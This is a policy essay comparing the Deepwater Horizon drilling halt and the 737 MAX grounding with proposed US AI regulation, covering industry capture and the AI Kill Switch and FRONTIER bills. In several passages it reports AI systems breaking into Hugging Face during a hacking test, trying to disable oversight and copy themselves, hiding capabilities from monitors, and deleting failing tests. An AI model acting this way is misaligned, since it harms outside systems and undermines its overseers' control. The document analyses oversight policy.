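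Interior responded by splitting the Service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue collection. Carrigan found that this barely changed how the staff worked together. On 10 July 2026 Interior merged leasing and safety again, leaving revenue separate. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the disaster's root causes were mainly operational failures by companies, and that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors, but it also called for fundamental reform to protect the regulators' political autonomy and technical expertise.

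### The halt and the injunction

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010 while preparing to leave a BP well in almost 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died, and oil escaped for almost three months. Obama gave Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, 30 days to review drilling safety. Salazar recommended a six-month halt. Obama considered it overnight and agreed, and no court or other agency had to consent.

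The order of 28 May suspended drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific. It stopped work on 33 wells and froze applications for new ones. Wells already producing oil could continue. The appeal ruling *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013) gives the dates.

| Date in 2010 | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Hornbeck, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sues with other companies | 10 |
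| 22 June | Judge Martin Feldman blocks the order | 25 |
| 8 July | The federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, refuses to suspend Feldman's ruling | 41 |
| 12 July | Salazar withdraws the order and issues a second one of the same scope | 45 |
| 29 September | The Fifth Circuit dismisses the government's appeal as moot | 124 |
| 12 October | Salazar lifts the second order | 137 |

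In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), Feldman applied the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" standard and still found that the companies would probably win. Salazar's safety report analysed the Deepwater Horizon and BP but not the dangers of the other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. The report discussed the added risks below 1,000 feet, but the notice to companies defined deep water as anything over 500 feet. Feldman saw no sign that Salazar had considered alternatives, such as stopping each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

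The government had better reasons than its order suggested. In water deeper than 500 feet, companies have to use floating rigs, which lack some of the safety advantages of shallow-water rigs, such as having the blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, at the surface. In one study, the preventer's blades, which should cut through the pipe, had failed on three of the six rigs tested. The government also feared that it could not handle a second blowout while fighting the first.

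This last point is a serious argument for a general halt, because it applies whichever rig fails next, though Feldman called it a "disturbing admission". The clean inspections also proved little if the inspectors or their rules were inadequate, as he partly acknowledged. His criticism of how the order was explained was stronger, because the order was a one-page memorandum that contained almost none of these reasons.

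### The experts' names

The safety report's summary recommended the halt and then stated that seven experts chosen through the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". Five of the seven publicly objected that they had never agreed to a blanket halt.

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traced the error by comparing drafts. At 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, Interior emailed the White House a draft summary that discussed the halt on its first page and put the sentence about the experts on the second, after a list of the safety measures they had in fact reviewed. At 2:13 a.m. the next morning, a White House aide returned two edited versions, both placing that sentence directly after the passage on the halt. Interior published the summary later that day without noticing the problem.

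Everyone the investigators interviewed at Interior denied intending to mislead. Salazar apologised to the experts, and some of them accepted that it was a mistake. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, concluded that Interior had not definitely broken the law on the quality of government information, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010). An honest mistake is plausible at that hour. But one expert asked why Interior had sought outside review of its safety recommendations but not of its most far-reaching decision. An AI agency that cites outside experts should publish the exact question each of them answered.

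The inspector general could read the emails, but Interior claimed they were privileged. In 2012 the House Natural Resources Committee complained that the department still had not properly answered an April 2011 request for documents about the edits. The committee's chairman recalled at a hearing that the inspector general had at first declined to investigate.

### Why winning in court did not restart drilling

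Feldman's injunction prohibited Interior from enforcing the May order. It neither required Interior to let drilling resume nor prohibited it from issuing another order. Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new one. Six days later a senior official repeated this at a meeting with the industry, and one executive who attended took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting. A company that restarted a rig would have paid for crew and equipment knowing that Interior could stop it again within days.

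The July order covered the same drilling as the May order but gave fuller reasons and cited much more evidence. The companies' lawsuit concerned the May order, so Feldman could not rule in that case on whether the July order was lawful. The Fifth Circuit then called the injunction "legally and practically dead" in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. Even after Salazar lifted the July order, companies had to show that they met new safety rules, and Interior issued the first permit for the kind of drilling it had halted only at the end of February 2011.

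Feldman later held Interior in contempt for its determined disregard of his injunction, and awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling on 9 April 2013 by two votes to one. Southwick accepted that Interior had set out to avoid the injunction's effect from the start, but found that it had done nothing the injunction prohibited. Feldman had blocked the May order because Interior had explained it poorly, and Interior had since supplied a better explanation. Southwick wrote that it "would be a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that Interior lacked the power to halt all drilling.

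Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod objected in dissent that the decision might encourage people to find creative ways around court orders. The majority's reading of the injunction is still sensible, because an agency that loses over a badly explained order should be able to correct it, especially if the danger is real. But the company then has to start over while the halt continues. Feldman also noticed that nearly everything in the July order had been available to Salazar before 28 May. Interior could therefore have explained the halt properly the first time, or stopped drilling for a few weeks while it wrote the explanation.

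An AI statute could send any reissued order straight to the judge who blocked the first, with a deadline of a few days. The agency would have to show what had changed. If it failed to satisfy the judge, the second order would lapse without the company having to file a new case.

### What the halt cost

Feldman described the economic effect as immeasurable. The whole offshore industry directly supported about 150,000 jobs, but much of it kept working during the halt. In July 2010 Interior officials expected about 23,000 job losses from the halt. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, projected the same month that the Gulf states would lose about 8,000 jobs and $2.1 billion in output. A federal review in September estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, after finding that rig operators had kept most of their crews.

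The commission estimated that the spill had caused tens of billions of dollars in economic losses. Suppose a second spill would have cost $40 billion and the halt cost $2 billion. The halt would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of another such spill by at least five percentage points. Before April 2010, a reduction that large would have seemed far too much to expect, because federal offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in 35 years. The BP well then released about 4.9 million barrels in three months. In May, nobody knew why the well had failed or whether the same equipment would work elsewhere, so a reduction that large was harder to rule out.

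The 2013 reversal cancelled the only money the court had awarded Hornbeck. The company had sued to end the halt, not for compensation.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

David Guest, a lawyer with an environmental group who supported the halt, argued in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the whole fleet until it knew the cause. Regulators did this to the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after one crashed off Indonesia the previous October and another in Ethiopia on 10 March, killing 346 people in all. China and the European Union grounded the plane first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one the next day, citing satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes.

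The FAA grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did, but that delay mattered less than the four months between the crashes. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor had caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification, including that of the software, to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

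The FAA handled the return to service better. In November 2020 it required each airline to install software that compared two sensors, separate some wiring, test the aircraft and retrain the pilots before flying the MAX again. It also inspected each newly built MAX itself instead of leaving this to Boeing. Airlines knew what work would end the grounding, whereas Salazar's May 2010 order had an end date but no list of repairs or tests that would let a safe rig restart sooner.

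### Late halts and broad ones

Lateness alone is poor evidence of capture, although both cases fit the view that an agency close to its industry acts too late. Congress had authorised the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers, partly because the agency could not employ enough engineers to do it all. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank were also late, partly because they wanted more proof. Acting quickly does not prove independence either, since China was the first to ground the MAX and was developing a competing airliner.

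Capture can also lead to unnecessary halts. Carpenter and Moss note that a company with influence over its regulator can use the regulator's powers to keep competitors out. This danger is greater in AI than in drilling, because AI has only a few leading developers and each could gain customers if the agency withdrew a rival's model.

A weak regulator is also more likely to halt everything at once. By May 2010 Interior could not rely on its own inspections to tell safe rigs from dangerous ones, so it had little basis for stopping only some of them. An AI agency that depends on developers for its test results would have the same problem after a serious accident.

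Hornbeck's victory suggests that a blanket halt without findings about each target is vulnerable in court, but it rests on one judge's preliminary ruling, and the Fifth Circuit never decided whether he was right. Salazar's second order was just as broad and lasted three months. The grounding of the MAX also covered every aircraft without a finding about each one, but Boeing supported it, so it never faced a serious legal test. It was also easier to justify than the drilling halt, because every MAX had the same software, whereas the 33 wells involved different operators, rigs and safety records.

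An order to withdraw one AI model would resemble the grounding. Every copy has the same weights, so a flaw demonstrated in one is a reason to stop them all. An order to halt every training run above a certain size would be closer to the drilling moratorium. The agency would have to explain what danger the runs shared, why it chose that size, and why it could not examine each run separately. If it gave those reasons only in a second order, as Interior did, developers would already have lost weeks of work.

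## How AI companies shape the rules that would bind them

The Minerals Management Service grew close to the oil industry over years of regulating it. American AI companies face few binding safety rules, and they are already helping to write the next ones. On 29 September 2026 six of them signed a one-page safety agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Its chief author was reportedly Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, one of the six companies.

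### The accord of 29 September

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Zuckerberg discussed it there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and later circulated a draft. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

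*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the other signatories were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign.

The accord has four layers of controls. It set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates.

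| Layer | Who chooses the people | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | The company | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks those controls | The company | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | The company | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
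| An independent committee of the board | The company's board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set minimum standards and good practice themselves. No agency has to approve the result, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company also hires its own auditor and must do so a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may take the job before anyone has decided what to test.

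The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company for deception if it falsely told its customers that it had passed an audit, but a company that dismissed its auditor and said so would probably have broken no law.

The committee of directors could be the most useful layer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, employees saw the danger and their superiors did not act. Directors who hear from the safety team and the auditor could overrule those superiors. But the directors need job security, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder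 votes and can replace the board.

The accord still goes further than federal law did. It covers models during training as well as after release, and it commits fierce competitors to the same four layers. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a start, and the text leaves room for later laws, but officials can also treat it as a reason not to legislate. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

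The task force cannot fine anyone under the accord, but its members have considerable power elsewhere. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one vice chair, Emil Michael, wrote the risk assessment behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Anthropic was contesting that assessment in court while it agreed audit dates with the task force. In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because there is no fixed penalty, a company may expect to get away with a breach if it is on good terms with the White House, or fear another letter from Commerce if it is on bad terms.

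### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published a much fuller proposal on 2 June 2026, a blueprint for a federal law on the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

The main clause would make some of today's voluntary government testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If the Center missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

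Khan considers this combination the weakest part of the design for catastrophic risks. Bad publicity and later lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company over lesser harms, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the test least effective when the Center is busiest. Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the government wins if the judge runs out of time, whereas here the company would win. Khan suggests giving the Center a limited extension instead. OpenAI would deny the Center a veto so that safety does not depend on a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that aim as legitimate but notes that denying the veto removes the only hard stop.

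Several other clauses would add oversight and could also help companies that are already established.

| Clause | Oversight it would add | How it could help established companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | An outsider checks the company's controls | The company picks and pays the auditor, and a newcomer has to meet the cost just as it catches up |
| Public safety reports | Outsiders can see how a company tested its models | The company decides what to leave out as secret |
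| Ban on federal use of untested models | The government can enforce it by refusing to buy | Agencies may have only a few large suppliers to choose from |
| Federal law replaces state safety laws | One national set of duties | State duties could end before the federal ones work |
| Legal protection for sharing safety information | Companies can warn each other about threats | Competitors could coordinate their releases |

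Replacing state laws is the most immediate risk. California's safety law is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. The federal regime would depend on tests, qualified auditors and measures of danger that mostly do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws when it passed the federal one, developers could spend years with fewer duties than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

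Khan thinks AI companies will have their most lasting influence through the technical measurements. OpenAI wants the Center to track recursive self-improvement, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The Center would develop the method with the companies and rely partly on their data. Whoever defines that measure largely decides which models count as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording.

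The blueprint is more than an attempt to avoid regulation, since OpenAI would accept compulsory tests, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and no blanket immunity from lawsuits. It would limit the tests to the most capable models to spare smaller developers. Whether that protects newcomers depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI left both questions open.

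### Amodei's power to block

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework along with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They proposed tests modelled on those in aviation, and government power to block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Two days later, Commerce forced Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline.

A power to block invites favouritism, because an official can delay one company's product while its competitors keep selling theirs. In June, Anthropic called for a fair and transparent statute. Such a statute would need to make the agency publish its tests and pass marks in advance, apply them to every model of similar ability, and give the developer the results. A developer could then show a judge that a competitor's model had failed the same test and stayed on sale. Anthropic could not do this in June, because no published standard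 linked a test result to a restriction.

Amodei's proposal could also benefit Anthropic, which has large testing teams and would probably get a model approved more easily than a newcomer. But a failed test would keep Anthropic's own products off the market, while OpenAI's blueprint would always let OpenAI release its model. Amodei's willingness to accept that risk is some evidence of sincerity, but it does not make the design sound. The FAA, for example, had the power to block aircraft but let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

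### Leniency, expensive rules and orders against a rival

A company with influence over its regulator can use that influence to escape enforcement. The accord makes this easy, because a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty and the public may never see the auditor's findings.

A large AI company can also support rules that only large companies can afford. The cost of a yearly audit is trivial for Google but could be serious for a start-up training its first leading model. This is harder to recognise as capture, because the company is asking for more regulation and the rule may well be justified. Pressure for an expensive rule is more suspicious if a cheaper one would provide the same safety, for example if government testers could do the work without charging the developer.

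Finally, a company can try to get an emergency order issued against a competitor. It can do this without lying, by reporting a real flaw in the competitor's model when nobody checks its own models for the same flaw. The company's motives can be mixed. A report from Amazon is said to have led to the order against Fable, and Amazon develops competing models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. An agency could reduce the risk by recording who reported the flaw and running the same test on that company's models before issuing an order.

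The remedies can conflict. A stronger agency can better discipline large companies, but its orders are also more valuable to anyone who can use them against a rival.

### Money and jobs

People who run or invest in AI companies gave MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump, some of its biggest personal donations in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Brockman also signed the voluntary safety pact for OpenAI.

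In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models but only asked OpenAI to delay one. The difference could be explained by donations or by the companies' behaviour, since OpenAI complied with the request, whereas Anthropic, by Sacks's account, had refused one. Telling these explanations apart would require the officials' records of why they ordered one company and asked the other.

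The AI industry also funds opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides can spend far more than most of the public groups that follow the subject.

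People also move between the industry and the government. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, attended the December meeting and previously worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their careers explain why the companies can easily get officials to listen, but they are not evidence that either official changed a decision to help a former employer.

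### What experts feared in 2024

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of capture in the United States. The interviewees worried mainly that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. The researchers counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

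- agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss (15 of 17)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- control of the information officials receive (9)
- officials' deference to high-status people and companies (7)
- influence over the media (7)

These counts show what a small group of specialists thought worth mentioning, not how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. A channel with 15 mentions is not necessarily twice as powerful as one with seven. The accord is a clear later example of agenda-setting. A company proposed the subject, wrote the first draft and recruited the other signatories within about a week.

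### Telling capture from expertise

Officials who adopt a company's proposal may have been persuaded by good evidence, so a single decision in the company's favor cannot establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

Drafts are among the best evidence of whether a company's influence reflects expertise or capture. At the Interior Department, the inspector general could compare versions of the drilling report and see who had moved the sentence about the experts. Comparing drafts of the accord would similarly show whether anyone proposed penalties or government-chosen auditors, who removed them, and what reason they gave. A change that a company requested and supported with test results suggests expertise. Capture is more likely if officials made the change without supporting evidence and it mainly saved the company money.

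Another check is whether people with no stake reach the same conclusion. At the December meeting, officials and the companies together "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies understand those discoveries better than almost anyone, but they have a reason to play down the danger. Independent cryptographers with access to the same material could check the assessment, and if they agreed with it, the companies' involvement would have done no harm.

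An inspector general could also compare how the agency treats similar cases. If two models fail the same test and the agency orders only one offline, the inspector can ask why, and can check whether the company that was spared had more meetings with officials or employed more of their former colleagues. There are only a handful of leading developers, so such comparisons will rarely be statistically convincing, and the inspector would have to rely more on the written reasons for each decision.

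### What regulators cannot do alone

The companies have a strong argument against requiring regulators to keep their distance from them. Khan notes that testing a leading model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and people who have worked on such systems, and that the government has little of this. Without company help, a regulator might miss a dangerous model or halt a safe one. The Fable case supports this point because officials learned of the bypass from another company, even though government testers had examined the model's safeguards before its release.

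This is a good reason to give regulators company data and advice, but a weaker one for letting the companies write the standards or choose the auditors. A regulator can require a developer to provide the model and its test records, invite comments from every developer, and still decide for itself what counts as a failure. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. Khan also points out that the government has assets the companies lack, including classified intelligence and knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons.

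### Remedies

Technical staff inside the agency would do most to reduce its dependence on the companies. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for the Center. Computing is a fairly small part of the cost, less than experts and secure facilities. OpenAI proposes special authority to hire quickly, but hiring quickly would not close the gap with industry pay. The agency may still attract people who want access to classified work or a few years of public service.

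The agency's AI staff will mostly come from the companies and may want to return. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, and bars officials from working on matters that affect their shareholdings. The second rule is important because AI staff often hold valuable shares in a former employer. A longer **cooling-off period** would make officials less tempted to please a future employer, but it would also deter good applicants unless the agency paid them while they waited.

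Recusal is harder in AI than in most industries. A former OpenAI engineer who is kept off OpenAI's cases might still favour OpenAI by being strict with Anthropic. But an agency that also barred former employees from every competitor's case would have almost nobody left to do the work. The agency could instead let former employees run tests while others decide whether to issue an order, and have a second team repeat any test whose result would take a competitor's model off the market.

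**Publishing contacts** takes fewer resources. The public knows who drafted the accord only because people at or near the meeting talked to reporters. A statute could require the agency to publish, within days, whom it met, what each company proposed and any draft text it received. Companies would still need confidentiality when reporting an unrepaired flaw, so the agency could disclose that contact at once and publish the details after the repair. A public log would omit conversations at state dinners unless officials had to report those too.

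**Independent funding** is most urgent for the auditors. The companies could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund that pays for the audits. The agency would appoint each company's auditor and replace it every few years. An auditor could then report a serious failure without losing its client. The levy should not depend on how many models the agency approves, or the agency would have a financial reason to approve them.

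Khan suggests that government staff could carry out the assessments, since there are only about five leading developers. That would end the companies' influence over their auditors but give more influence to the president, who can dismiss the head of the agency that employs the assessors. Congress could also keep private auditors, appointed from the common fund, and let a company accused of failing a government test present its auditor's results to a judge.

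## Two American drafts: the AI Kill Switch Act and a model law that allows seizure of hardware

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down an AI model already in use, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint the government could never block a model. The bill comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, drafted a much broader law in 2024 that would let the president stop all work on advanced AI. Congress has passed neither.

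### The break-in at Hugging Face

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion a week before OpenAI's disclosure, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the intrusion together with a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, that it had been measuring the models' hacking skills by prompting them to attempt complex attacks.

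*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to this incident and to the June order against Anthropic, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". But the text Lieu published is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in helped the sponsors argue for the bill but probably did not shape its wording, which fits neither incident well.

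### Which companies and which incidents

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes developers that keep a powerful model entirely to themselves and those whose sales are still small.

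The Secretary must update these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, taking into account national security, the cost to small businesses and any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. The department would thus largely decide which companies it can give orders to.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these counts:

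- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

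The last item is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The power is narrow in another respect, because the Secretary cannot act on a likely danger until an incident occurs.

The June order against Fable would probably have failed this test. Someone had found a way around the filters, but nobody reported that Fable had pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or caused damage on that scale. Lieu's office lists deployed models with "insufficient guardrails" among the problems the bill addresses, but weak guardrails alone are not a covered incident.

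The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws, and OpenAI was running a structured test of hacking skills when its models escaped. The Secretary could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the models reached the internet. OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the bill does not define "other structured testing". The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects anything outside the test.

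### From the order to the inspection

The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian computer networks. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither can veto the order.

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It can require the company to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the whole system down. The list does not include halting a training run, but it is not exhaustive, so an official could argue that an order can require that too.

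The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of what the system did), tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The agency has to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. These are some of the best provisions in the bill. A halted agent can restart somewhere else, so the company's own confirmation is not enough. Anyone who later investigates whether the order was justified will also need the model and its records.

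Before any emergency, companies would have to build the means to shut their systems down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. California and New York allow only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. An agency that depends on reports with a 15-day deadline could start responding two weeks late. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

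Nonpublic information that a company submits is exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order, the actions required and the company concerned, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to publish it. The bill also does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence or give it written reasons for the order.

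### An order from day 0

Suppose the Secretary orders a company to withdraw its main model. The table follows the bill's deadlines, then assumes the D.C. Circuit moves as quickly as it did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. In that case, the court ruled on a stay 30 days after Anthropic filed and on the merits after 200 days.

| Day | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary issues the order | Bill |
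| 2 | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | Bill |
| 7 | Latest date for the Secretary's decision, with silence counting as a refusal | Bill |
| 8 | The company files in the D.C. Circuit | Assumption |
| 38 | The court decides whether to suspend the order | Pace of Anthropic's case |
| 60 | Last day on which the company could have filed | Bill |
| 208 | The court rules on whether the order was lawful | Pace of Anthropic's case |

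The request on day 2 does not suspend the order, and it goes to the same official who issued the order. The bill does not specify whether the court can grant a stay, so the company could presumably ask for one under the ordinary rules. It could also go to court sooner, because the bill does not require it to ask the Secretary first. But the judges have no deadline, whereas a judge must rule within 24 hours on the takeover of a failing financial company. An eighteen-day order, like the one against Fable, would end almost three weeks before the stay ruling in this example.

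If the company defied the order, the Secretary could fine it up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing. A week of defiance would cost at most $140 million, which is 28% of annual model revenue for the smallest company the bill covers, one earning $500 million a year from its models. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than complying. The attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance, which is a stronger threat because executives who disobey a judge risk being held in contempt.

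A clause near the end of the bill weakens the fines by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but the clause also applies to emergency orders. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed could therefore leave a dangerous model running for weeks without being fined. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the clause.

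### The missing checks, and a rival bill

The bill has no second decision-maker, no expiry date, no conditions for lifting an order, no dedicated inspector general and no compensation for a company that the Secretary wrongly shuts down. Homeland Security's existing inspector general could investigate an order, but the Secretary who issued it could block the inquiry on national-security grounds.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the same month, includes some of these checks. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders.

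| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an order | An incident that has occurred | A present or impending risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Can it halt training? | Not listed | Yes |
| How long it lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
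| What the company sees | Nothing specified | All the information the Secretary relied on, if it asks for a hearing |
| When a court can step in | From the first day | After a final order, except on constitutional claims |
| Notice to Congress | No deadline | 3 days |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

Orders under the FRONTIER Act must also state what would end them. To renew one, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. This rule would prevent a repeat of 2010, when the Interior Department replaced its blocked drilling halt with another of the same scope. An order binds anyone, such as a cloud provider, who knowingly helps the company continue the activity.

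Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's only hearing during the first 45 days is before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. An order like the one against Fable could begin and end before any court could review whether it was reasonable. The Kill Switch Act allows an immediate lawsuit but lets an order run indefinitely. Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates with the Kill Switch Act's access to a court.

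The Kill Switch Act leaves existing powers in place, so Commerce could still send another export letter. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable. This might include a request by telephone, since the clause applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. An official could avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger. The clause would also block orders under the Kill Switch Act on the same ground, unless Congress amended that act to refer to it.

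Neither bill is close to becoming law. In October the Kill Switch Act was in committee with twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Brakes and targets

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out that no law requires developers to be able to turn off their models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive fast, and expects companies with good controls to win more customers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, notes that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

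These arguments support the duty to build a switch much more strongly than the Secretary's power to use it. The poll, as Lieu's office describes it, was about the capability, and a voter who wants every model to have an off switch may still want a judge to approve its use. The best argument for the emergency power itself is Lieu's point about export law. The government has already shown it will take a model offline, and an explicit statute at least gives the company a defined route to court.

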